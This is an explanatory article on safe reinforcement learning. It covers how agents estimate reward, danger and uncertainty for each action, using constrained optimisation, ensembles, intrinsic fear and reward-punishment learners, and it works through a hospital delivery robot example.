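# Estimating reward, danger and uncertainty for each action in reinforcement learning

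## The three estimates and how they become a choice

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions lead to good results. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and arrives in a new state. The agent's policy is the rule that maps states to actions. *Bayesian Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning* (van der Vaart, 2026) uses a self-driving car as an example. The state is what the car perceives, and the actions are steering and braking. Reaching the destination brings a positive reward, and breaking a traffic rule might bring a large negative one.

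The usual agent reduces each action to one number, its expected reward, so late arrivals and traffic offences are measured on the same scale. A more cautious design estimates three things for each action: the reward it should bring, the harm it may do, and how unreliable the agent's lack of data makes both estimates.

A hospital delivery robot might have three routes to a ward. Route A is a long, quiet corridor. Route B is a shortcut through a loading bay where the robot has driven only a few times. Route C, which the robot has driven many times, runs past a crowded waiting room. The robot estimates a reward of 10 for A, 14 for B and 12 for C. The harm to avoid is a collision with a person.

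### Reward value, danger value and the Bellman update

The agent learns a reward value, Q_R(s,a), which is the total future reward it expects if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The immediate reward is a poor guide because an action can affect rewards long after the agent takes it. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, usually makes later rewards count for less.

One way to learn this number would be to wait until the end of every episode (one complete run of the task) and add up what came in. Such totals vary a great deal from run to run. Most modern methods therefore rely on a consistency condition, as van der Vaart explains: the value of the present state should on average equal the immediate reward plus the value of the next state. The Bellman update turns that condition into a learning rule:

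Q_R(s,a) ← r + γ · Q_R(s′,a′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy takes there. The right-hand side is the target value. Suppose the robot values route B at 14, sets out, receives a reward of −1 for the first minute of driving, and reaches a spot it values at 11. With no discount, the target is −1 + 11 = 10, so the robot moves its estimate for B part of the way from 14 to 10. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network produces the estimates, and training adjusts its weights to bring its output closer to the target.

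The designer also supplies a second signal, called the cost, that marks harm during training, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Applying the same update to cost instead of reward gives the danger value Q_C(s,a), the expected future harm after taking action a in state s. If a collision ends the episode and the designer applies no discount, the danger value is the probability of a collision. A network trained to output the danger value is called a safety critic.

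### The constrained problem and its price on harm

Two values per action do not yet say what the agent should do when they conflict. The standard formal answer is the constrained Markov decision process, which Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, trace to work by Altman from 1999. Write J_R(π) for the total reward that policy π earns on average and J_C(π) for the total cost it incurs on average. The problem is then:

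maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

The number d is a danger limit, the highest estimated harm the designer allows. Here it applies to a whole episode, while other methods set a limit for each action.

Standard algorithms maximize a single quantity and have no place for a side condition. The usual remedy moves the condition into the objective by means of a Lagrange multiplier λ, a number that cannot fall below zero:

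max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_R(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − d)

The multiplier sets the penalty per unit of harm. Training alternates between improving the policy under the current multiplier and adjusting the multiplier. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as tending to rise while the policy violates the limit and fall otherwise. Suppose the limit is 0.10 and the robot collides on 16% of its trips. With a step size of 50, the multiplier rises by 50 × 0.06 = 3, and the next round of training penalizes collisions more heavily. If the collision rate later drops to 4%, the multiplier falls by 3.

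For any given value of the multiplier λ, the agent can train with an ordinary algorithm on the modified reward r − λ · c, where c is the cost. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) states that this procedure converges to the optimal policy in the limit of infinite data, because the penalized problem and the constrained one have the same optimal value. Convergence is less reliable with finite data and neural networks. A common refinement adds a squared penalty for violations, but *CSPO* (2026) warns that in deep reinforcement learning this can make the multiplier rise sharply and oscillate, so engineers often have to tune it separately for each task.

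A limit on J_C is also weaker than it seems, because it constrains only an average over episodes. A robot that drives perfectly by day and recklessly by night can satisfy it if few episodes take place at night. In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) sort safety requirements into three levels: constraints that always hold, constraints that hold with a stated probability, and constraints that the method only encourages. They place a limit on expected total cost in the weakest level. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a stricter formulation, which imposes the constraint at every time step rather than on the total.

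### One score or two

Subtracting weighted harm from reward produces a single number again. *SHAPO* (2026) defines this number as the value of an action when the agent collects reward minus λ times cost, which equals Q_R(s,a) − λ · Q_C(s,a). Why should an agent learn the two parts separately when it could learn this combined value directly?

A designer who sets the collision penalty by hand has to get it right before training begins. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) observes that good penalty coefficients can be difficult to find and do not guarantee that the constraint holds. If the robot's routes A, B and C have average danger values of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.09, a penalty of 20 per collision gives summed scores of 9.6, 13 and 10.2, and B wins easily. At a penalty of 200 the scores are 6, 4 and −6, and A wins. The choice switches from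 B to A at a penalty of about 133, and the designer can't work out from the ward delivery task whether the penalty should be above or below that.

The sum also hides rare harm. With a penalty of 20 for hitting someone, a one-in-twenty chance of doing so lowers route B's score by only one point, to 13. A perfectly safe route with a reward of 13 would get the same score, and so would a route with a reward of 33 that ends in a collision every time. The score alone doesn't show which of these routes it came from.

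Keeping danger values separate from reward lets people tighten the danger limit without retraining the agent first, which a single combined score does not allow. For example, a hospital that decides to halve its tolerance for collisions can apply the new limit to the stored danger values right away. This advantage is limited because Q_R and Q_C, the reward and danger estimates, both assume that the agent keeps following its old policy after the first action. A stricter limit changes that policy, so the agent eventually has to relearn both values.

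In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) give the best defence of the single score. They prove that some finite penalty for failure is always large enough to make the optimal behaviour safe, and that any larger penalty works too. They call a state safe if the agent can avoid failure forever from it. The other states are doomed because failure is already inevitable, as when a car is too fast and too close to an obstacle to brake in time. If failure always follows within a bounded time once it is inevitable, raising the penalty lowers the value of every doomed state without limit. It doesn't change the value of safe states, because an agent that stays among them never incurs the penalty. With a large enough penalty, every doomed state is therefore worth less than every safe one, and an optimal agent never moves from a safe state to a doomed one.

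How large the penalty must be depends above all on how long disaster takes to arrive. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derive a sufficient size for a version in which a failed agent pays C at every step for ever:

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest reward per step, and H is the number of steps within which a doomed agent must fail. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the formula gives a penalty of about 0.11 for H = 10, 1.7 for H = 100 and 151 for H = 500. Massiani and colleagues find the same exponential growth. They also show that the required penalty depends on the shape of the task reward. For a simulated satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, any positive penalty works if the only reward is for reaching the right orbit. If the reward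 is instead for being near the right height regardless of speed, the penalty has to reach 111.

These proofs cover fewer cases than most applications need. Both assume deterministic dynamics, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. Massiani and colleagues guarantee safety only in the sense of zero risk, and they say that penalties alone are ill-suited to tasks where the designer allows some risk. In their counterexample, an agent can stay put for no reward or take a rewarding action that leads to failure, and the risk limit allows it the rewarding action one time in ten. Only a penalty of 10 makes that mixture of the two actions optimal. But both actions then score zero, so an agent that fails every time is also optimal. Massiani and colleagues also leave open whether the guarantee holds when a neural network stores the values, because the values of safe and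 doomed states then depend on the same weights.

A single score can work well in practice. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark on simulated robots in which penalty methods beat a well-known algorithm designed for constrained problems. Rao and colleagues recently proposed a joint value that takes the smaller of a task value and a safety value instead of adding them, so high reward cannot make up for low safety. They report almost no violations after training in simulated control tasks, though their method still has to learn the safety value separately, and faster than the joint one. A large penalty looks adequate when the designer forbids all failure and the dynamics are fairly predictable. The case for two values is much stronger when some risk is tolerable or the tolerance may change.

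### Chance and ignorance

A danger value of 0.05 can mean that the agent has driven a route a thousand times and collided on fifty, or that it has hardly driven there and is guessing. Researchers call randomness in the outcomes themselves aleatoric uncertainty, and more data cannot remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little data or knowledge, so more data could remove it. In van der Vaart's example of a self-driving car, uncertainty about the weather later in the day is aleatoric. Uncertainty about how well the tyres grip in a kind of weather that never occurred in training is epistemic, because some driving in that weather would resolve it.

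People step out of the waiting room on route C unpredictably, but the robot knows how often, so its uncertainty there comes from chance. Its uncertainty about the loading bay comes from ignorance. A danger value alone does not distinguish these cases, so the agent also needs some measure of its own ignorance.

### How an ensemble produces a mean and a standard deviation

The most common measure of uncertainty comes from an ensemble, which is several networks trained on the same task from different starting points or data samples.

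1. The designer creates, say, five safety critics with identical architecture and gives each its own random starting weights.
2. All five train on the agent's experience. Each may see its own random resample of the data, a technique called bootstrapping, or the same data in a different order.
3. Where data are plentiful, training pushes all five towards the same answer. Where data are scarce, little pulls them together, and the differences they started with remain.
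4. At decision time the agent feeds the current state and a candidate action to all five and collects five danger estimates.
5. The average of the five is the mean danger. Their standard deviation, the typical distance from that average, measures epistemic uncertainty.

An ensemble of reward networks gives a mean and a standard deviation for reward in the same way. For the three routes the results might look like this:

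| Route | Mean reward (standard deviation) | Five danger estimates | Mean danger | Standard deviation | Mean plus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 (0.5) | 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.01, 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.006 | 0.026 |
| B | 14 (3) | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| C | 12 (0.5) | 0.09, 0.09, 0.09, 0.09, 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |

The five danger estimates for Route B add up to 0.25, so their mean is 0.05. Four of them are 0.04 below the mean and one is 0.16 above it. The squares of these distances add up to 0.032, which averages to 0.0064, so the standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.08. Four critics give the loading bay a lower danger estimate than the quiet corridor, while the fifth gives it the highest estimate of any place in the building.

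The last column is one form of the upper estimate of danger, which is the danger value raised to allow for epistemic uncertainty. A designer can instead multiply the standard deviation by a different number before adding it, or use the highest estimate from any member, which gives 0.03, 0.21 and 0.09.

When critics each output a single number, the ensemble measures only how much they disagree. *Mind the Uncertainty* (Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues, 2023) estimates both kinds of uncertainty with one ensemble, in which every network predicts a bell curve for the next state, with a centre and a width. The average width measures aleatoric uncertainty, the noise that the networks predict in the world. Epistemic uncertainty is measured by how much the centres and widths vary between networks. For example, if five networks all predict that a gust may push the robot half a metre either way, aleatoric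 uncertainty is high and epistemic uncertainty is low. If each network instead predicts a precise landing spot and the five spots differ, epistemic uncertainty is high, even though the world may have little noise.

Disagreement is a useful signal only if the ensemble members differ. Van der Vaart notes that networks with the same architecture tend to converge on the same predictions. They can then agree even on states that none of them was trained on. Experiments are needed to test whether disagreement rises where the estimates are wrong.

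### Other sources of a spread

In Bayesian methods, the designer specifies a prior, which is a probability distribution over possible networks before any data, and a likelihood, which gives the probability of each observation under a given network. Bayes' theorem combines them into a posterior distribution over networks. The epistemic uncertainty is the spread of danger values across networks drawn from this posterior. The posterior can't be computed exactly for neural networks, so researchers approximate it. According to van der Vaart, these approximations are harder to implement and tune than simple ensembles and often perform no better. In van der Vaart's statistical tests, the data also violated the assumptions of the standard likelihood on every benchmark.

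Dropout takes less computation because it needs only one network instead of several. It randomly switches off part of the network during training and was originally designed to prevent overfitting. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015) showed that such a network can be interpreted as an approximate Bayesian model. To get a spread, the agent leaves the random switching on at decision time, runs the network many times and measures how much the answers vary. But a fixed dropout rate injects the same noise after ten episodes as after ten thousand, so the spread may not shrink as the agent learns. *Concrete Dropout* (2017) addresses this by learning the rate from the data. In its reinforcement learning experiment, the rate and the measured epistemic uncertainty both fell as observations accumulated.

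*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses randomized priors to prevent ensemble collapse. Each member's estimate is the sum of the outputs of two networks, one that learns and one with random weights that never change. Where there are data, the learning network compensates for the fixed one, and the members agree. Elsewhere, nothing corrects the fixed networks, which differ between members, so some disagreement remains.

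A distributional critic, which is easy to mistake for a member of this family, learns the whole range of returns that an action may bring, whereas an ordinary critic learns the average. For route C it could learn that 91 trips in 100 end well and 9 end in a collision. That spread is aleatoric, and it stays the same however long the critic trains. *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* (O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues, 2017) accordingly distinguishes the uncertainty it estimates, which is due to having a finite amount of data, from the spread of the returns. An agent can use a distributional critic to account for bad luck, but it needs several of them, or another method, to account for its own ignorance.

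### Why uncertainty has to pass through the Bellman update

Suppose the robot has passed the door of the loading bay hundreds of times but has rarely gone further. It can predict the first few metres of route B almost perfectly. If it measured uncertainty one step at a time, route B would look well known, although the robot can predict little of what happens behind the door.

The cause is the target value. Ordinary supervised learning uses targets supplied from outside and treats them as true, whereas the Bellman update calculates the target for the present state partly from the network's own estimate of the next state's value, which may be poor. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2022) explains that visit counts can measure the agent's uncertainty about an immediate reward, but a measure of uncertainty about long-run value has to include the uncertainty in the targets. Ensembles can have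 a similar problem. If all five members train towards one shared target, their predictions can agree closely even though the target is itself an uncertain estimate. Letting each member build targets from its own estimate of the next state's value preserves the disagreement.

O'Donoghue and colleagues give the principle a mathematical form. Let ν(s,a) be the local uncertainty, what the agent does not know about the reward and the next state at this step, expressed as a variance (the square of a standard deviation). The uncertainty u about the long-run value then obeys its own Bellman equation:

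u(s,a) = ν(s,a) + the average of u(s′,a′) over the next states and actions

The equation thus carries uncertainty about the far end of the loading bay back, step by step, to the decision at the door. Under assumptions that include episodes of finite length, u is provably never smaller than the true posterior variance of the value, though it can be larger. *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (2023) derives a modified equation whose solution is exactly the posterior variance, and *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023) traces the excess in the older equation to aleatoric uncertainty about the values of the next state.

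The equation adds variances; adding standard deviations instead would overstate the uncertainty of long plans. O'Donoghue and colleagues compare an action that brings one random reward with an action that starts a chain of ten smaller ones, with the same total variance of 1. After 100 tries of each, the agent's estimate of either total has a standard deviation of 0.1. A method that adds up the standard deviations of the steps gives 0.1 for the single reward but 0.32 for the chain. In their experiment, the agents sought out uncertainty to learn, and the one that added standard deviations wasted many more episodes on the inferior chain. A cautious agent with the same flaw would make the opposite error and reject long plans that it understands well.

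### From estimates to a choice

The simplest rule sets a danger limit, discards every action above it and takes the most rewarding of the rest. If the check runs before each action and rejects those that fail, it is a guardrail. The choice depends heavily on which danger estimate the rule uses. With a limit of 0.10 on mean danger, all three routes pass, and the robot takes B for its reward of 14. If the same limit applies to the mean plus one standard deviation, B fails at 0.13, and the robot takes C, the better of the other two. A limit of 0.05 on that upper estimate also removes C, so the robot takes the long corridor. Not everyone accepts choosing C over B, since B has a higher mean reward and a lower mean danger than C.

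Penalizing danger cannot reproduce this sequence. If the upper estimate of danger is multiplied by a fixed weight and subtracted from the reward, instead of being limited, B scores highest when the weight is below about 38.6 and A scores highest when it is above. Route C, the choice under a limit of 0.10, never scores highest. The constrained problem gives a different result again, because its solutions may choose between routes at random. If the limit of 0.10 applies to the average of the upper estimates, the best policy takes B on 71% of trips and A on the rest, for an average reward of 12.84, compared with 12 for C. However, B goes through the loading bay, which a guardrail on each action would forbid.

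Designers can also penalize uncertainty itself by subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean reward. Any multiple above 0.8 moves the robot from B to C. No multiple moves it on to A, because the reward estimates for A and C are equally certain and the rule doesn't include danger. Vlastelica and colleagues' planner subtracts a penalty for aleatoric uncertainty but adds a bonus for epistemic uncertainty, because the agent can learn something in unfamiliar places. It applies a separate large penalty whenever the predicted probability of entering a forbidden region exceeds a threshold, whichever kind of uncertainty is responsible. One of their test environments has three bridges over lava: a long one with walls, a shorter one without, and the shortest, where random gusts can blow the agent off. Practice makes the bridge without walls safer but doesn't reduce the danger from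 gusts on the shortest one. Once an agent has finished learning, the bonus has no purpose, and a designer may well turn it into a penalty.

Besides choosing among existing actions, an agent can change an action by slowing down. Thomas and colleagues describe a car approaching a pedestrian. At high speed, the car reaches a point where even immediate braking is too late, but a car that planned several steps ahead would have slowed before that point. The car needs to look ahead no further than the time it takes to stop, so a slower car can use shorter predictions. For the robot, driving slowly through the loading bay is in effect a fourth route, with a lower reward and its own danger estimates. It also gives the robot time to get sensor readings before it is committed.

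Sometimes no action passes. If the limit on the upper estimate were 0.02, even the quiet corridor would fail, at 0.026. The agent then needs a fallback, commonly a second policy designed only to keep it safe. Thomas and colleagues compared their method with two designs of this general kind. Recovery RL trains a safety critic separately from the reward and switches to a recovery policy when the critic predicts a violation. SQRL combines a Lagrange multiplier with a filter that rejects actions its safety critic rates as too risky.

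The agent can also stop and ask a human. *Some Supervision Required* (2022) explores a related idea, using measures of epistemic uncertainty to control how an outside "oracle" policy enters the agent's training. Epistemic uncertainty is a sensible trigger for asking because it marks the cases where someone else may know more. On route B the critics disagree, and a porter who works in the loading bay could settle the matter. On route C the critics agree on 9% and the porter has no better figure, so a person would only need to decide whether 9% is acceptable.

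## Separate learners for reward and punishment

Massiani and colleagues proved that a large enough penalty for failure makes optimal behaviour safe, but they left open whether this holds when a neural network stores the values. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, describe one way it can fail. They study the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns a reward value for every action and usually takes the action with the highest value.

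A DQN typically trains on a replay buffer, a store of recent experience. Early in training the agent fails often, so the buffer holds many failures and the network learns low values for the actions that caused them. As the agent improves and stops failing, new experience replaces the old failures, and the training data no longer keeps the values of fatal actions low. Those values drift as the network adjusts its weights to fit other states, until the agent tries a fatal action again. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Lipton and colleagues compare the result to a self-driving car that has to hit pedestrians occasionally to remember that it shouldn't. Keeping all past experience doesn't solve the problem, because failures become an ever smaller share of the data. A larger penalty doesn't solve it either, because the penalty disappears when the failures leave the buffer.

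### Intrinsic fear

Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network, the fear model. It takes in a state and outputs a number between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that a catastrophe will follow within a fixed number of steps, the fear radius. The designer has to say which states count as catastrophes. Training then works as follows:

1. The agent acts as usual, and each step goes into the ordinary replay buffer.
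2. When a catastrophe occurs, the states within the fear radius before it go into a danger buffer. The earlier states of that episode go into a safe buffer. With a radius of 20 and a crash at step 100, roughly the last 20 states count as dangerous and the first 80 as safe.
3. After every step, the fear model trains on a small batch of states. Half come from the danger buffer, with the label 1, and half from the safe buffer, with the label 0.
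4. The DQN trains towards a target from which the agent has subtracted the fear of the next state.

With no discount, that target is:

y = r + max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) − λ · F(s′)

F is the fear model's output, and λ, the fear factor, sets its weight. Half of every batch comes from the danger buffer, so the fear model keeps training on old accidents no matter how rare new ones become.

Because half of each training batch consists of danger states, F overstates the probability of catastrophe when such states are rare. Suppose they make up 1% of everything the agent has stored. A classifier that fits the balanced batches perfectly then outputs 0.5 for a state of average danger, which precedes a catastrophe one time in a hundred, and about 0.84 for a state that precedes a catastrophe one time in twenty. The output ranks states by danger, but a designer couldn't compare it with a danger limit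 of 0.10. It can still work as a penalty, since the fear factor sets the scale anyway.

The fear radius matters more. Lipton and colleagues found that if the radius is too small, the fear model predicts danger only in states where catastrophe is already inevitable, and the penalty then doesn't seem to help. A larger radius lets the agent correct its course while it is still some distance from the catastrophe. They also found that training with a large fear factor was more stable when they raised the factor gradually from zero.

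Fear changes the agent's objective, so it could make the agent avoid places that a good policy needs to visit. Lipton and colleagues bound the resulting loss for rewards between 0 and 1. If an optimal policy is in the danger zone at most a fraction ε of the time, an agent that optimizes reward minus fear loses at most λ · ε of average reward, where λ is the fear factor. The original optimal policy has an average fear penalty of at most λ · ε, so the best policy under the new objective must score at least the optimal reward minus λ · ε, and removing the penalty can only raise its score. With a fear factor of 2 and 1% of the time in the danger zone, the loss is at most 0.02 per step. If the only good route runs along a cliff edge and ε is one half, the bound is 1, which is the entire range of the reward, so the theorem guarantees nothing. A second theorem covers a fear model learned from finite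 data, whose errors reduce reward by less as the number of labelled examples grows.

A standard DQN kept returning to catastrophic states throughout training, even on two toy problems: a one-dimensional world that Lipton and colleagues designed for the experiments, and Cart-Pole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Agents with intrinsic fear learned to avoid catastrophe indefinitely. On Atari games, where every lost life counted as a catastrophe, intrinsic fear raised the reward in Seaquest and Asteroids, reduced deaths in Asteroids, and produced its largest improvement in Freeway.

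Intrinsic fear keeps separate memories of danger and reward, but then combines the two into one score. It also has no measure of uncertainty. Its labels become outdated, because states that preceded a crash early in training stay in the danger buffer after the agent has learned to drive through them safely.

### Learning the worst case

Intrinsic fear learns from accidents that happen under the policy the agent followed. The MaxPain algorithm instead estimates how much harm could follow if the agent tried to cause it. Roboticists usually treat punishment as negative reward, but some evidence suggests that the brain has a separate system for it. Elfwing and Seymour introduced MaxPain in 2017, in *Parallel reward and punishment control in humans and robots*, to investigate whether this separation has any computational advantage.

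MaxPain splits each reward r into a positive part, r⁺ = max(r, 0), and a negative part, r⁻ = min(r, 0). It learns a value for each:

Q⁺(s,a) ← r⁺ + γ · max over a′ of Q⁺(s′,a′)

Q⁻(s,a) ← r⁻ + γ · min over a′ of Q⁻(s′,a′)

Punishments are negative numbers, so the minimum in the second line picks the most painful next action. Q⁺ is the reward the agent can expect if it takes action a and then seeks as much reward as possible, and Q⁻ is the punishment it can expect if it takes action a and then seeks as much pain as possible. Reversing the preferences of the pain-seeking policy gives a pain-avoiding policy, which favours the actions with the least punishment to come. In the later deep versions of MaxPain, the agent chooses its actions from a mixture of the goal-seeking and pain-avoiding policies, with weights w and 1 − w.

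A learner that seeks pain produces a more useful map of danger than one that avoids it. Suppose a robot is driving toward a wall and can turn away at any point. A collision gives a punishment of 1 and ends the run, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the learner assumes that the robot will always turn away in time, only the final move into the wall has any danger, so driving up to the last free spot before the wall looks as safe as driving across the middle of the room. If the learner assumes that the robot will head for the wall, the final move has a danger of 1, the move before it 0.9 and the one before that 0.81. Danger then rises gradually as the robot approaches, and a pain-avoiding policy keeps its distance. The extra distance is unnecessary if the robot steers perfectly, but if its wheels sometimes slip, it provides a safety margin even before the first slip.

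Seeking danger can also supply more data. Suppose one in twenty trips through the loading bay ends in a collision. A cautious robot that tries the bay twice has a 90% chance of seeing no collision, and may then conclude that the bay is harmless. If it collides on one of those trips, it may put the risk at one half and never return to correct that estimate. A robot that deliberately drives through 200 times gets an estimate with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points.

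MaxPain has the first advantage but not the second, because it pursues pain only in its update rule. The robot itself moves towards goals and away from pain. Wang and Uchibe (2026) report in *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* that the pain-avoiding part of such systems often dominates data collection, so the pain-seeking value has too few training examples.

The worst case also overstates the risk to an agent that tries to avoid harm. Almost every building contains something to crash into, so Q⁻ is rarely zero. With a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.9, a move ten steps before a collision would still have about 90% of the collision's danger, and the map would barely distinguish near from far. Unlike the danger value Q_C, Q⁻ doesn't assume that the agent keeps following its own policy. It measures how close harm is and how severe it could be, not the probability of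 an accident.

Deep MaxPain, from 2018, replaced the tables of values with neural networks. Wang and Uchibe credit it with showing that learning the punishment value directly also improves the learning of the reward value. *Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy* (2024) then softened the strict maximum and minimum into weighted averages, so that one badly estimated action has less influence on the targets. It also addressed the shortage of painful examples by giving each learner its own replay buffer. For every step, it calculates how strongly the action belongs to the pain-seeking policy π⁻ rather than the goal-seeking policy π⁺:

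D = π⁻(a|s) / (π⁻(a|s) + π⁺(a|s))

If the pain-seeking policy would choose the action with probability 0.6 and the goal-seeking policy with probability 0.2, D is 0.75. The punishment learner trains on steps with high D, and the reward learner trains on the rest. This rule sorts steps by how risky the action looked in advance, whereas intrinsic fear sorts states by what happened afterwards. An action that looked harmless but led to a collision could therefore end up in the reward buffer, and the punishment learner would never train on it.

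### Seeking danger in simulation

The main objection to letting an agent actually pursue harm does not apply in a simulator. *Reinforcement Learning for Low Probability High Impact Risks* (Hunt, 2019), a master's thesis at Curtin University in Australia, demonstrates a system that seeks out both dangerous and rewarding actions during simulated training. It learns to estimate each action's potential reward and danger, and the uncertainty in both. At run time, the system uses these estimates to avoid risks while it carries out its tasks. It provides all three estimates that the delivery robot needs, while intrinsic fear and the MaxPain systems do not measure uncertainty.

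Deliberate failure helps most with the rare events in Hunt's title. If one ordinary trip in a thousand ends in a collision, an agent needs about 3,000 trips for a 95% chance of seeing one. A policy that seeks collisions and has one on every tenth trip, on average, needs 29 trips for the same chance. Collisions are then far more common in the training data than in normal driving, but this need not distort the danger values. The agent learns a separate value for each action in each state, and how often it chose an action in training doesn't change what that action leads to.

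OATML (2019), a machine learning group at the University of Oxford, starts from the same idea. Its agents learn common dangers in simulation, where experiencing them is acceptable, and must then recognize them in places they have not seen. For example, touching a hot oven is dangerous in any kitchen.

The drawback is dependence on the simulator. Practice makes an agent more certain about the dangers in the simulator, but it may make the agent equally certain about a real floor that is more slippery than the simulated one.

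### Two policies that restrain each other

In the MaxPain systems up to 2024, the reward learner and the punishment learner do not directly influence each other's values. The agent combines them only when it chooses an action. The reward learner can therefore assign a high value to a route through places that the pain-avoiding policy would never enter. Wang and Uchibe's klDMP connects the learners during training by making each policy the other's prior, meaning the default behaviour from which the other policy departs only as far as its own values justify.

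For the goal-seeking policy, the default is the pain-avoiding policy. The learner maximizes reward minus a penalty of 1/η times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. The best policy under this objective has a simple form:

π⁺(a|s) is proportional to π_avoid(a|s) · exp(η · Q⁺(s,a))

The delivery robot's routes A, B and C have reward values of 10, 14 and 12. With η = 0.5 and a default that treats all routes alike, the robot takes route B, the loading bay, on 67% of trips. Suppose the default is instead the pain-avoiding policy, which chooses A with probability 0.70, B with 0.05 and C with 0.25. The formula then gives 40% for A, 21% for B and 39% for C. Raising η to 1 reduces the default's influence and increases B's share to 52%.

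The same weights enter the Bellman target, so reward passes back mainly through actions that the pain-avoiding policy allows. The punishment learner, in turn, uses the goal-seeking policy as its default. This concentrates the search for pain on routes the robot is likely to take, which should correct some of the exaggeration in a pure worst-case estimate.

The connection limits how much the tolerance for harm can be changed without retraining, because the reward values in klDMP already include a particular degree of caution.

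Early in training, both defaults come from poor estimates. A default that gives an action almost no probability also stops value from propagating through that action, and the learners can then keep each other from correcting a mistake. Wang and Uchibe therefore blend each default with a uniform one. With a softening of 0.3, the default is 30% uniform and 70% learned policy.

They first tested the method in two grid worlds, a U-shaped maze of 9 by 9 cells and a three-room maze of 36 by 19. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 0.1 for each collision. In a preliminary test with fixed defaults, lowering η changed the goal-seeking policy smoothly from taking short cuts to keeping clear of obstacles. When both policies learned at once, with η set to 1,000 and no softening, the agent took short cuts and learned too little about risk. With a softening between 0.3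 and 0.6, it converged faster to short paths while collisions stayed low. The separate replay buffers mattered most when the coupling was strong. Agents with one shared buffer, or none, often ended up taking short cuts, while those with two buffers balanced speed and safety.

The second set of tests used a simulated Turtlebot3, a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner, in three mazes. The goal was worth 5 and a collision cost 0.5. Wang and Uchibe compared four methods over five runs each and plotted the path lengths and collision rates as curves:

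| Method | What it learns | Result in the robot mazes |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | One value for reward and punishment together | Longest paths and most collisions, especially with three rooms |
| Soft Q-learning | One value, with softened targets | Far fewer collisions than DQN, but still long paths |
| The 2024 version of Deep MaxPain | Two values, learned independently | Fast early drop in collisions and efficient paths, but variable collision rates with three rooms |
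| klDMP | Two values, with each policy as the other's prior | Slightly slower start, competitive paths and steadier collision rates |

Two separate values look better than one in this comparison, at least for combining short paths with few collisions. The evidence that coupling them helps is weaker. Wang and Uchibe scanned for the klDMP settings that performed best on these tasks, choosing an η of 1,000 and a softening of 0.6, whereas the older methods kept their best settings from earlier work. At that η, a difference of 0.01 in reward value multiplies an action's weight by about 22,000. With five actions, a default that is 60% uniform can favour one action over another by little more than four to one. The pain-avoiding policy can therefore determine which action is favoured only when reward values are almost equal, although small effects may accumulate through the Bellman targets. The 2024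 method also ran with an η of 10,000, so the comparison changes both the coupling and η. Wang and Uchibe offer the interaction between the learners only as one possible explanation for the steadier results.

A constrained formulation would enforce a limit on harm, but none of the four methods does. Wang and Uchibe note that safe reinforcement learning tries to prevent failures, while reward-punishment learning uses them as training signals. Learning from failures is acceptable in a simulator. Wang and Uchibe leave uncertainty for future work, as one of several signals that might be added to the same scheme.

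### Fear that follows uncertainty in people

An agent should give danger more weight in an unfamiliar place than in one it knows well, so no fixed weight suits both. *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* (Mahajan et al., 2024) proposes that the brain handles this by giving fear more influence when outcomes are less predictable. Mahajan's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Safe Learning in Humans and Machines* (2025), explores the same conflict between safety and efficiency in strategies that combine several value functions.

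The model has two learners. The instrumental system learns an ordinary value for each action from rewards and punishments together. The Pavlovian system learns only how much punishment to expect in each state, and it pushes the agent towards a built-in defensive response such as pulling back. A weight ω between 0 and 1 balances the two systems, with higher values giving the Pavlovian system more influence.

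To set the weight, the model keeps a running average Ω of the size of its prediction errors, whatever their direction. After each step with an error δ:

Ω ← Ω + β · (|δ| − Ω)

ω = min(1, κ · Ω)

Here β determines how fast the average changes and κ scales it. Psychologists call this average Pearce–Hall associability. Large surprises strengthen fear, and accurate predictions weaken it.

This measure of uncertainty combines uncertainty from ignorance with uncertainty from chance. Suppose a shock counts as 1 and a person knows for certain that a stimulus brings one 20% of the time. The person's expectation of 0.2 is too low by 0.8 on one trial in five and too high by 0.2 on the rest, so the average error is 0.32. At 50% the average error is 0.5. Neither figure falls with more experience. In the main simulation, one move in ten doesn't go as intended, so the weight on fear settled at 0.42 rather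 than at zero. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can't distinguish between kinds of uncertainty.

A running average of past errors also reacts only after an outcome differs from what the agent expected. An agent crossing an unfamiliar area where nothing has happened yet makes no errors, so its fear doesn't rise, and in the grid-world simulations Ω starts at zero. By contrast, an ensemble whose members disagree could signal danger in the loading bay before the robot's first accident there.

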